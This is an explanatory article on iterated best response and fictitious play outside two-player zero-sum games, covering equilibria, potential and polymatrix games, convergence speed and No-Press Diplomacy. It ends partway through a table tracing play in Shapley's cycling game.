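# Best-response policy iteration and fictitious play in games that are not two-player zero-sum

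## Equilibria, best responses and the two procedures

Iterated best response (IBR) and fictitious play (FP) are procedures for finding stable ways of playing a game, meaning any situation in which several parties make choices and each party's result depends on everyone's choices. In both procedures, every player starts with an arbitrary way of playing and repeatedly replaces it with the best reply to the other players. Players in IBR reply to what the others did last, while players in FP reply to what the others have done on average so far.

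Since 2016, researchers have combined both procedures with neural networks that learn to choose moves and evaluate positions. In the fullest attempt, *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. The classical theory is strongest for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Much of it does not carry over to games outside this class, such as road congestion, contract negotiations and Diplomacy.

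### Games, policies and equilibria

In a normal-form game, $N$ players each choose one action at the same time. Player $i$ has a finite set of actions $A_i$ and receives a reward $r_i(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ that depends on everyone's action. A policy $\pi_i$ is a probability distribution over $A_i$. A profile $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)$ consists of one policy for each player, and $r_i(\pi)$ is player $i$'s expected reward when the players draw their actions independently from these policies. The subscript $-i$ refers to all players except $i$.

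Two drivers, A and B, approach each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve to their own left or their own right. They pass safely if they choose the same side and are stuck if they do not.

| Rewards (A, B) | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A **best response** is a policy that earns a player the most against fixed policies of the others:

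$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})=\arg\max_{\pi_i'} r_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}).$$

At least one best response always plays a single action, because a random policy's reward is an average of its actions' rewards and so cannot exceed the largest of them. If B goes left with probability 0.6, A's best response is to go left every time. Anthony and colleagues warn that a best response can be arbitrarily bad against any policy other than the one it was computed against.

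A **Nash equilibrium** is a profile in which every policy is already a best response to the rest, so that for every player

$$r_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi_i'} r_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}).$$

John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. The road game has three: both drivers go left, both go right, or each tosses a fair coin. The coin-tossing equilibrium gives each driver an expected payoff of only ½, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone, since both sides of the road are equally good against a driver who tosses a coin.

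In an **ε-Nash equilibrium** no player can gain more than ε by deviating. This relaxation is needed partly because some three-player games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which a computer cannot write down as fractions. A small ε means that the incentives to deviate are weak, but the policies may still be far from every exact equilibrium, as *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) points out.

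**NashConv** adds up those incentives over the players:

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} r_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-r_i(\pi)\Big].$$

NashConv is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both drivers go left with probability 0.6. They pass safely with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Either driver could raise this to 0.6 by always going left, a gain of 0.08, so the profile is a 0.08-Nash equilibrium with a NashConv of 0.16.

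All of this assumes that players randomise independently. A **coarse correlated equilibrium** (CCE) drops the assumption. It is a distribution $\mu$ over joint actions such that no player would do better by committing in advance to one fixed action $a_i'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[r_i(a)\big]\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

One example of a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a roadside signal that shows "both left" half the time and "both right" the other half. Drivers who obey it always pass each other, while one who ignored it and always went left would pass only half the time. No pair of independent policies produces this pattern. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but many CCEs are not Nash equilibria, so reaching a CCE is a weaker result than reaching a Nash equilibrium.

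**Regret** looks back over a sequence of play. After $T$ rounds with profiles $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$, player $i$'s regret is

$$R_i^T=\max_{a\in A_i}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r_i(a,\pi_{-i}^t)-r_i(\pi^t)\Big],$$

the difference between the reward of the best single action in hindsight and the reward the player actually collected. Regret and CCE are two views of one quantity. If $\mu$ is the record of joint play, with each round weighted equally, then $R_i^T/T$ is exactly what player $i$ would gain by deviating from $\mu$ to a fixed action. When everyone's regret per round falls to ε or below, the record of play is an ε-CCE.

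### Why policy iteration works for a single learner

The learning systems built on IBR and FP borrow their structure from policy iteration, a method for one decision-maker in an environment that does not adapt. The environment has states $s$. An action $a$ brings a reward and moves the environment to a new state according to fixed probabilities. A policy now gives the probability of each action in each state, and its **value function** is the total reward it can expect from a state onwards,

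$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_k \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],$$

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, keeps the sum finite.

Each round has two steps. The evaluation step computes $V^\pi$ for the current policy π. The improvement step then computes $Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma V^\pi(s')]$, the value of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following π afterwards, where $s'$ is the next state. The new policy π′ picks the action with the highest $Q^\pi$ in each state.

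A one-off change is obviously safe. That changing every state at once is safe too takes a short argument. By construction $V^\pi(s)\le Q^\pi(s,\pi'(s))$: following π′ for one step and then π is at least as good as following π throughout. The same inequality holds at the state where that step leads, so two steps of π′ followed by π are at least as good as one. Repeating the substitution gives

$$V^\pi(s)\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_0+\gamma V^\pi(s_1)\big]\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2V^\pi(s_2)\big]\le\dots\le V^{\pi'}(s).$$

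No state's value decreases, and unless π was already optimal, at least one state's value increases. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process ends at an optimal one.

When the environment contains other learners, player $i$ can still compute a $Q$ for each action, but the expectation now runs over the others' actions under their current policies $\pi_{-i}$. If all players improve in the same round, the rewards and next states come from their new policies, while the inequalities above compare options against the others' old policies. The argument fails even in the road game, which has a single state. If driver A goes left and driver B goes right, each earns 0. A correctly computes that going right would earn 1 if B stayed right, and B correctly computes the same for going left if A stayed left. Both switch, and both still earn 0.

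Having the players update one at a time restores the improvement guarantee only for the player who is updating. That player gains against the others' current policies, but the gain may come at the others' expense, and their next updates may undo it. In rock-paper-scissors, players who take turns best-responding cycle through the three actions forever.

### The two update rules

IBR is the multi-player version of that improvement step. In round $t+1$ every player adopts

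$$\pi_i^{t+1}\in \mathrm{BR}_i\big(\pi_{-i}^{t}\big).$$

IBR uses only the latest policies in each round and outputs the policies from the last round. Anthony and colleagues liken it to single-agent policy iteration in self-play, a popular method for games such as chess and Go.

The mathematician George W. Brown proposed FP in 1951 as an iterative way to solve games; the "fictitious" play was a simulation in the player's head. In Brown's original version the players updated alternately, while current usage has them update together. Write $b_i^t$ for player $i$'s response in round $t$. The FP rule is

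$$b_i^{t+1}\in \mathrm{BR}_i\big(\mu_{-i}^{t}\big),\qquad \mu^{t}=\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t} b^k .$$

The output is the average, not the last response. Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, write the two-player rule as an update of each player's own average $x_i$, which is easier to program:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\frac{t\,x_i^{t}+b_i^{t+1}}{t+1}.$$

The average moves a smaller fraction of the way towards each new response, about one per cent by round 100. Letting the steps become infinitesimal gives continuous-time fictitious play, $\dot x_i=(b_i-x_i)/t$, which theorists often prefer because it is easier to analyse.

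Start the two drivers again with A on the left and B on the right. Under IBR they swap sides every round and never pass. Under FP they also swap in round two, but each has now seen the other go left once and right once, so both are indifferent. If both break ties in favour of left, they meet there in round three. From then on each driver's record leans left, left is the best response to it, and neither moves again. (A less convenient tie-breaking rule can keep them missing each other.)

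With three or more players, "the average of the others' past play" can mean either the average of their joint actions or the product of their individual averages. Suppose two opponents both went left in half the rounds and both went right in the other half. The joint average gives probability one half to each of these two combinations, while the product gives one quarter to each of the four possible combinations, including two that never occurred. The best responses to these two averages can differ. Anthony and colleagues use the joint average in their definitions, as does the formula for $\mu^t$ here if $b^k$ is the joint play of round $k$. With two players, the two averages are the same because each player has only one opponent.

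### What two players with opposed interests gain

A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always add up to zero, so one matrix $M$ of the row player's rewards describes the whole game. Four properties of these games make an equilibrium worth computing in advance.

They have one value. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_x\min_y x^\top M y=\min_y\max_x x^\top M y=v,$$

where $x$ and $y$ range over the two players' policies. It makes no difference who has to reveal a policy first, and every equilibrium pays the row player the same amount $v$.

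Equilibrium policies come with a worst-case guarantee. A row player who uses one earns at least $v$ on average, whatever the opponent does.

The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable. Suppose $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both equilibria of a game with value $v$, and the row player follows $x$ while the column player follows $y'$. The policy $x$ guarantees the row player at least $v$, and $y'$ limits the row player to at most $v$, so the row player's expected payoff is exactly $v$. Neither player can improve on this by deviating, so $(x,y')$ is also an equilibrium. The two players can therefore solve the game independently and still play an equilibrium together.

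Two-player zero-sum games are also quick to solve. The row player wants the largest $v$ for which some policy $x$ satisfies $\sum_i x_i M_{ij}\ge v$ against every column $j$. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The road game has none of the first three. Its equilibria are worth 1, 1 and ½ to each driver. If A follows the equilibrium in which both go left and B follows the one in which both go right, both get 0. Neither policy guarantees a driver more than that, although each belongs to one of the best equilibria in the game. So a procedure that returns a Nash equilibrium of such a game gives each player a policy that works if the others play their parts of the same equilibrium, but is not guaranteed to work otherwise.

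### How hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium

The fourth property, fast computation, also appears to be lost when players' interests are not opposed. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three players, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two players a few months later. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-complete in general two-player games with $n$ actions per player, even if ε only has to shrink like one over a polynomial in $n$ (Tim Roughgarden, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, 2018).

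PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, a shorter article in *Communications of the ACM* with the same title as the 2009 paper, defines the class through a puzzle called End of the Line. The puzzle uses a network of one-way links with far too many nodes to list. Each node has at most one predecessor and one successor, and a short program computes both for any node. Given a node with a successor but no predecessor, the task is to find another node where a line starts or stops. One must exist, because a line in a finite network that cannot merge or loop back on itself has to stop somewhere, but following the line link by link may take exponentially many steps.

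A problem belongs to PPAD if a fast translation turns it into End of the Line, and it is PPAD-complete if End of the Line also translates into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method that works for all games would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. These problems include approximating fixed points of continuous functions, for which decades of effort have produced no fast method. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, and the evidence against one is somewhat weaker than for NP-complete problems. NP-complete problems are hard because a solution may not exist, whereas Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium does. Asking for a particular equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total reward, restores this difficulty and makes the problem NP-complete.

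This still holds after OpenAI's disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm for logical satisfiability beats every truly exponential running time but is still much slower than polynomial, and PPAD-completeness never depended on the hypothesis. Finer running-time estimates that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported.

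PPAD-completeness concerns the worst case, so a particular game may still be easy, but someone running IBR or FP should not expect either procedure, or any other simple update rule, to find Nash equilibria quickly in every game. *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that update rules that always converge to Nash equilibria exist for all nondegenerate games (roughly, games without coincidental ties). It also conjectures that if the steps of any such rule were efficient to compute, all of PPAD would be easy, and confirms this for three families of rules. If the conjecture is right, tuning the update will not produce an efficiently computable rule that works in every game.

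### Why "zero-sum" stops helping at three players

A game with more than two players can have the same difficulties as a general two-player game even if its rewards always sum to a constant. Any two-player game with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ can be made zero-sum in every outcome by adding a third player who has only one action and receives $r_3=-(r_1+r_2)$. The third player has no decision to make, so the original two players' incentives and equilibria are unchanged.

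Adding a third player who funds the drivers' payoffs makes the road game zero-sum. This player pays out 2 when the drivers pass each other and nothing otherwise. Two drivers who follow different equilibria still get stuck. Every two-player game can be made zero-sum this way, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player games in general. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this device in 1944 and called the added party a "fictitious player", a term unrelated to fictitious play.

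A zero-sum game between two teams does not necessarily have the good properties of a two-player zero-sum game. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for these team games, even when every reward is a sum of interactions between pairs of players. The two-player case is easy because each side is a single decision-maker facing a single opponent.

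### No-Press Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, for example, players need each other even though the game is formally zero-sum under the scoring that Anthony and colleagues use for evaluation. A win is worth 1, and the survivors of an unfinished game split 1 equally, so the total is constant.

Seven players command units on a map of Europe, and whoever owns a majority of its 34 supply centres wins. Each turn, all players write orders in secret and reveal them together; there are no dice. Units are equally strong, and a province holds only one. If France orders Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders Munich to Burgundy, both moves fail. A French unit in Marseilles can *support* France's move, which then succeeds by two to one, unless an Italian attack on Marseilles cuts the support. Players may also support each other's units. "No-Press" means that players cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through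 their orders.

Anthony and colleagues count about $10^{22}$ possible combinations of orders on the first turn. The median over movement turns in human games is near $10^{46}$, and the largest they found is about $10^{64}$. No computer can work out an exact best response in a game this large.

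## Checking whether the game is one where the procedures converge

Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in Diplomacy, and even with them, IBR and FP would not be guaranteed to converge. Both procedures converge only in games with the right structure, and they converge in different senses. When IBR converges, the latest policies stop changing and form a Nash equilibrium. When FP converges, the averages of past play approach the set of Nash equilibria, so their NashConv tends to zero, but the actions may keep changing forever, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

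Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, trains one network to imitate the agent's own past play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies only to this averaging network, not to the latest response.

| Game | How to recognise it | IBR, one player at a time | FP averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-interest or potential | One function gives every player's gain from changing action alone | Stops at a Nash equilibrium | Approach the equilibria |
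| Two-player zero-sum | The two rewards add up to zero | Can cycle | Approach the equilibria |
| Zero-sum polymatrix | Rewards are sums over pairs of players, and everyone's rewards total zero | Can cycle | Approach the equilibria |
| Nondegenerate 2×2 | Two players with two actions each, no coincidental ties | Can cycle | Approach the equilibria |
| Nondegenerate 2×n | Two players, one with two actions, no coincidental ties | Can cycle | Approach the equilibria |

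### Potential games

A game is a **potential game** if a single function $\Phi$ of the joint action gives every player's gain from changing action alone:

$$r_i(a_i',a_{-i})-r_i(a_i,a_{-i})=\Phi(a_i',a_{-i})-\Phi(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

Monderer and Shapley introduced the general definition in 1996. In the simplest case, an identical-interest game such as the road game with two drivers, everyone receives the same reward, and that reward is $\Phi$. Congestion games also meet the definition. In these games, players choose among resources such as roads, and the payoff from using each resource depends only on how many players use it.

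We can test whether a game has a potential without guessing $\Phi$. The test uses two players and two actions for each, with everyone else's actions fixed. The two players take turns switching actions until both are back where they started, and we add up the mover's gain at each of the four steps. The game has a potential exactly when this sum is zero for every such loop. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In one direction around the loop, the mover gains 2 at every step, so the sum is 8 and the game has no potential.

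Some games fail the test only because of how their rewards are scaled or shifted. Multiplying a player's rewards by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the other players' actions, doesn't change that player's best responses. FP therefore converges in any game that such changes turn into an identical-interest game or a two-player zero-sum game. For two-player games, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether such changes exist.

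Suppose three drivers each choose road A or road B. Road A costs a driver $1+2k$ when $k$ others are on it, and road B costs $2+2k$. The potential is the sum of the costs the drivers would face on joining their roads one at a time. With all three on A, the potential is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

| Drivers on A | Cost to each on A | Cost to each on B | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | – | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
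| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | – | 6 | 12 |

These are costs, so an improvement lowers the potential. When all three drivers are on A and one moves to B, that driver's cost falls from 5 to 2, and the potential falls by the same amount, from 9 to 6. After that, no driver benefits from moving. Switching to B would raise the cost of a driver on A from 3 to 4, and switching to A would raise the cost of the driver on B from 2 to 5.

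The same reasoning proves that IBR converges in every finite potential game, provided players update one at a time and switch only when they strictly gain. Each switch raises $\Phi$ by exactly the mover's gain, so no joint action can occur twice. There are finitely many joint actions, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by deviating alone.

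The proof uses only the sign of each change in $\Phi$, so it also covers games in which $\Phi$ rises whenever a deviating player gains, even if the two amounts differ. If players of an exact potential game ignore gains of ε or less, they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium after at most $(\Phi_{\max}-\Phi_{\min})/\varepsilon$ switches. Without this threshold, the path can be very long. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum by stepwise improvement.

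### When everyone updates at once

The proof breaks down if the three drivers respond simultaneously. When all three are on A, each sees that B would cost 2 if the others stayed, so all three move to B, where each incurs a cost of 6. Each then sees that A would cost only 1 if the others stayed on B, so all three move back. They switch roads together forever, and the potential alternates between 9 and 12. A training run that replaces every player's policy in the same iteration can fail in the same way, even in a game with a potential.

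Smaller steps can restore the upward movement. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, study rules in which each player maximises total past reward minus a penalty that discourages extreme policies. FP is the limiting case with no penalty. Let $\Delta$ be the change in all players' policies in one round and $\eta$ the learning rate. The players' separate gains add up to at least $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/\eta$, and the interference between their moves lowers the potential by at most $L\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/2$, where $L$ bounds the curvature of $\Phi$, so the potential never falls when $\eta$ is at most $1/L$. The players may still stall far from equilibrium, because these rules respond to accumulated rewards, and a long history can outweigh the advantage of the currently best policy.

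FP takes smaller and smaller steps without any penalty, and Monderer and Shapley proved that its averages approach the Nash equilibria of every finite potential game. Let $x^t$ be the profile of the players' individual averages after round $t$, and let $\Phi(x^t)$ be the expected potential when players draw their actions independently from those averages. Every player then moves a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards a best response. If the moves did not interact, the potential would rise by $1/(t+1)$ times NashConv. Interactions involve at least two such fractions multiplied together, so for some constant $C$ that depends on the game,

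$$\Phi(x^{t+1})-\Phi(x^t)\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{NashConv}(x^t)}{t+1}-\frac{C}{(t+1)^2}.$$

Summing over all rounds shows that the terms $\mathrm{NashConv}(x^t)/(t+1)$ have a finite sum, because the total rise in $\Phi$ is bounded and the terms $C/(t+1)^2$ have a finite sum. Since the series $\sum 1/(t+1)$ diverges, NashConv cannot stay above any positive level forever. It also cannot keep returning to one, because the averages move slowly. If NashConv equals ε in round $t$, it stays above ε/2 for a number of rounds proportional to $t$. Each such stretch adds at least a fixed amount to the sum, so there can be only finitely many of them, and NashConv tends to zero.

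This proof assumes that players respond to the product of the others' individual averages, so with three or more players it does not automatically cover the joint average that Anthony and colleagues use. In the three-driver game, both averages lead to the same best responses because each driver's cost is a sum of separate effects from the other two drivers.

If these drivers follow simultaneous FP, all starting on A and breaking ties alike, their records stay identical, so one number $p$, the frequency of A so far, describes all of them. The expected cost of A is $1+4p$ and that of B is $6-4p$, so A has the lower expected cost when $p$ is below 5/8 and B does when $p$ is above it. The drivers play A, B, A, B, A, A, B, A in the first eight rounds, which makes the frequency exactly 5/8. It then keeps crossing that value by ever smaller amounts. The limit is a Nash equilibrium, because both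 roads have the same expected cost when all three drivers independently choose A with probability 5/8. In the actual run, however, all three take the same road in every round.

The order of updating affects which equilibrium FP finds. If the drivers start again from all on A but take turns updating, their records soon differ, and they settle with two on A and one on B. The same happens in the simultaneous run if one driver breaks a tie differently in round nine. FP does not generally require all players to update at the same time. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2016) proved convergence results for a version in which players may sit out some rounds.

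### Zero-sum games built from pairs

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that FP's averages approach the equilibria of every two-player zero-sum game. The result extends to certain games with many players. In a **polymatrix game**, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others, has to use the same action in all of them, and adds up the rewards:

$$r_i(a)=\sum_{j\ne i} r_{ij}(a_i,a_j).$$

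FP converges if all players' rewards also sum to zero for every joint action. The separate two-player games need not be zero-sum.

Ewerhart and Valkanova (2019), in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, proved this for continuous-time FP, and Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, give a short version of the argument. Measure time by $s=\log t$, so that each average moves according to $d\pi_i/ds=b_i-\pi_i$, where $b_i$ is the current best response. Let $V$ be NashConv. The players' rewards under π total zero, which leaves

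$$V=\sum_i r_i(b_i,\pi_{-i})=\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i} r_{ij}(b_i,\pi_j).$$

As time passes, $\pi_j$ moves towards $b_j$. A switch from one best response to another does not make $V$ jump, because the two earn the same at the moment of the switch. Hence

$$\frac{dV}{ds}=\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\big[r_{ij}(b_i,b_j)-r_{ij}(b_i,\pi_j)\big]=\sum_i r_i(b)-V=-V.$$

The sum $\sum_i r_i(b)$ vanishes because the game is zero-sum, so $V$ shrinks like $e^{-s}$, or $1/t$ in the original time $t$, for any number of players. Ordinary FP follows the continuous path more and more closely as its steps shrink, and Park and colleagues conclude that every limit point of its averages is a Nash equilibrium. However, the $1/t$ rate does not carry over from the continuous path to ordinary FP.

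This proof needs both conditions. Ewerhart and Valkanova also show that zero-sum games with many players do not in general have the convergence property. The pairwise structure requires that the effect of one player's action on another's reward never depend on what a third player does. Diplomacy lacks this structure, because whether Germany's order stops France from entering Burgundy can depend on whether Italy cuts the support from Marseilles. The road game with an added player who funds the drivers' payoffs also lacks it, because the payment depends on whether the two drivers match and so cannot be split into a part for each driver.

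Pairwise structure is also not enough if the players' rewards do not sum to zero. The team games that Bernasconi and colleagues proved hard consist of pairwise interactions, but teammates gain together, so the pairwise rewards do not cancel.

In a zero-sum polymatrix game, any CCE yields a Nash equilibrium if each player independently plays their actions with the same frequencies as in the CCE. Procedures that find CCEs therefore also find Nash equilibria in these games.

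FP takes less computation if a polymatrix game is also *anonymous*, meaning that rewards depend on how many others choose each action and not on who they are. In *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games*, Kara and Başar (2025) have each player record only these counts. With five players and three actions, this shrinks a player's reward table from 243 entries to 45. Expected rewards against the counts equal those against the individual records, so this version converges under the same conditions as ordinary FP. Anonymity alone does not guarantee convergence, so the game must still be zero-sum or have a potential. The three-driver game is anonymous and polymatrix, and FP converges in it because it has a potential.

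### Two players, one of them with two actions

Miyasawa proved in 1961 that FP converges in 2×2 games, whatever the rewards. A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the probability of player 1's first action and $q$ that of player 2's. Player 1's advantage from the first action over the second is a straight line in $q$, say $\alpha(q-q^*)$, and player 2's is $\beta(p-p^*)$. Scaling rewards by positive constants makes α and β each equal to 1 or −1 without changing any best response. Consider the function

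$$F(p,q)=pq-q^*p-p^*q.$$

If α and β are both 1, the players respond as they would if both received $F$; if both are −1, as if both received $-F$. If α is 1 and β is −1, they respond as if player 1 received $F$ and player 2 received $-F$, and the remaining case swaps these two. The game is thus equivalent either to an identical-interest game or to a zero-sum game, and FP converges in both. (If a player's advantage does not depend on the opponent at all and is not zero, that player always chooses the same action, and the opponent soon settles on a reply.)

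The exception is a player who is always indifferent. Miyasawa's theorem relies on a particular tie-breaking rule, and Monderer and Sela showed in 1996 that with a different rule, FP can fail to converge in some 2×2 games. Suppose player 1 always earns zero, while player 2 wants to match player 1's action. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) describes a tie-breaking rule that makes an indifferent player's frequencies swing forever between two fixed levels. If those levels are 1/4 and 3/4, player 2 keeps switching actions, and its frequencies never catch up with its current best response. Adding a small random number to each reward removes such permanent ties.

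In 2005, Berger extended the convergence result to nondegenerate 2×n games, in which one player has two actions and the other any number. The second player's belief about the first is still a single number, which keeps the geometry simple. When both players have three actions, fictitious play can fail to converge.

Berger's theorem for 2×n games assumes that players maximise expected reward. In *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026) construct a 2×3 game in which continuous-time FP fails to converge because the two-action player judges actions by their worst outcomes, as measured by conditional value-at-risk. The theorem therefore does not guarantee convergence for risk-averse agents.

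*An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (2026) also lists a few more specialised classes for which convergence has been proved. These include certain supermodular games, in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others, and symmetric games with an evolutionarily stable strategy that uses every action. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group playing differently would do worse than the rest of the population. Convergence is not guaranteed in every coordination game, since *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) mentions counterexamples.

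### How long convergence takes

These theorems are about the limit, which the procedures may approach too slowly for the result to matter. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs a two-player identical-interest game in which the shared rewards increase along a spiral. The table below shows the reward each player receives when both have six actions, with blank cells indicating a reward of 0.

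| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | | | | | 3 |
| Row 2 | | 6 | | | 7 | |
| Row 3 | | | 10 | 11 | | |
| Row 4 | | | 9 | | 8 | |
| Row 5 | | 5 | | | | 4 |
| Row 6 | 1 | | | | | |

Suppose play starts in the lower left corner, where both players earn 1. Under one-at-a-time IBR, the row player moves up to a payoff of 2, the column player moves across to 3, and after ten such updates play reaches 11, the only pure equilibrium. FP has to follow the same spiral, but its players compare totals over the whole history, so they repeat each step until it outweighs everything before it. The accumulated rewards grow at least 1,680-fold between the second and third layers of the spiral, and by a larger factor for each later layer.

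With $n$ actions per player, FP needs at least on the order of $4^n\big((n/2-2)!\big)^4$ rounds, however it breaks ties. For 20 actions this is about $3\times10^{30}$, up to a constant factor. A random starting point reduces the expected number of rounds only by a factor of about $n^2$.

FP can converge even more slowly with more players. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in some potential games with $n$ players and only two actions each, FP needs $2^{\Omega(2^n)}$ rounds to reach a $2^{-n}$-Nash equilibrium, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. The penalised rules, which soften the best response, can also take exponential time in two-player potential games, even when the accuracy ε shrinks only polynomially with the number of actions. Gradient descent does not take exponential time at that accuracy, so it may be a better choice than FP in a known potential game.

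The classical bound for two-player zero-sum games is weak. Robinson's proof implies that NashConv falls at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ when the players have $m$ and $n$ actions. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$, which simulations seemed to support. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), found a run of fictitious play that converges much more slowly, but it required an adversary to break ties between best responses throughout. Later work confirmed Karlin's rate under fixed tie-breaking rules for some families of games, including versions of rock-paper-scissors, so the conjecture still looked plausible for practical purposes.

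*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refutes this version as well. Its game has ten actions per player, and no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. FP plays within one copy for a long time, then moves to the next. Each move undoes part of the earlier progress, which slows convergence to a rate of $t^{-1/3}$.

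Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that no rate $t^{-c}$ with a fixed $c>0$ holds for all games. For every whole number $k\ge2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which NashConv falls like $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first round. They verified the construction in the proof checker Lean. At $k=4$, which takes 20 actions per player, reducing NashConv tenfold requires 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times under Karlin's rate.

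The $1/t$ rate of continuous-time FP therefore doesn't predict how fast a program that takes discrete steps will converge, but choosing the step sizes differently can recover that rate. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) choose the step size that minimises NashConv in each round, subject to a small minimum that keeps the procedure from getting stuck. They prove a $1/t$ rate for two-player zero-sum games, with a constant that depends on the game. The method has to compute NashConv for many candidate step sizes, which takes little computation for a small matrix but is impractical when even one exact best response is too hard to compute.

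FP may also approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. Take the zero-sum game in which the row player's rewards are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac14\\0&1&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The game's value is 1/4, and the row player can guarantee it by playing the top row with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While the row player's average policy is strictly inside that range, the column player's best response is the third column, against which both rows earn the same. The row with the higher past rewards therefore keeps its lead, and the row player repeats it until the average leaves the range. Moon proves that in games of this kind, if the average starts outside the equilibrium range, it never converges to a single policy under any tie-breaking rule. The average does start outside the range when players begin without prior beliefs.

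Successive averages still get closer together, because each new round counts for less. A stopping rule based on the average's change in the last round will therefore be satisfied eventually in any game, whether or not FP is converging. NashConv is safer to monitor, since it tends to zero here even though the average keeps moving.

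## Recognising games in which play cycles

In many games outside the convergent classes, fictitious play cycles around an equilibrium forever. Early in a run, this can be hard to tell from slow convergence.

### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley published the first example in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* in 1964. In his game, relabelled slightly here, two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. The row player earns 1 for matching the column player. The column player earns 1 for being one step ahead of the row player, where 1 follows 3.

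| Rewards (row, column) | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3. Under fictitious play, the row player picks the column player's most frequent number so far, and the column player picks the number after the row player's most frequent one. If both start on 1 and keep their current action when there is a tie, play stays in one cell for a while before moving to the next.

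| Stay | Cell | Rounds | Row's counts of 1, 2, 3 afterwards | Column's counts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
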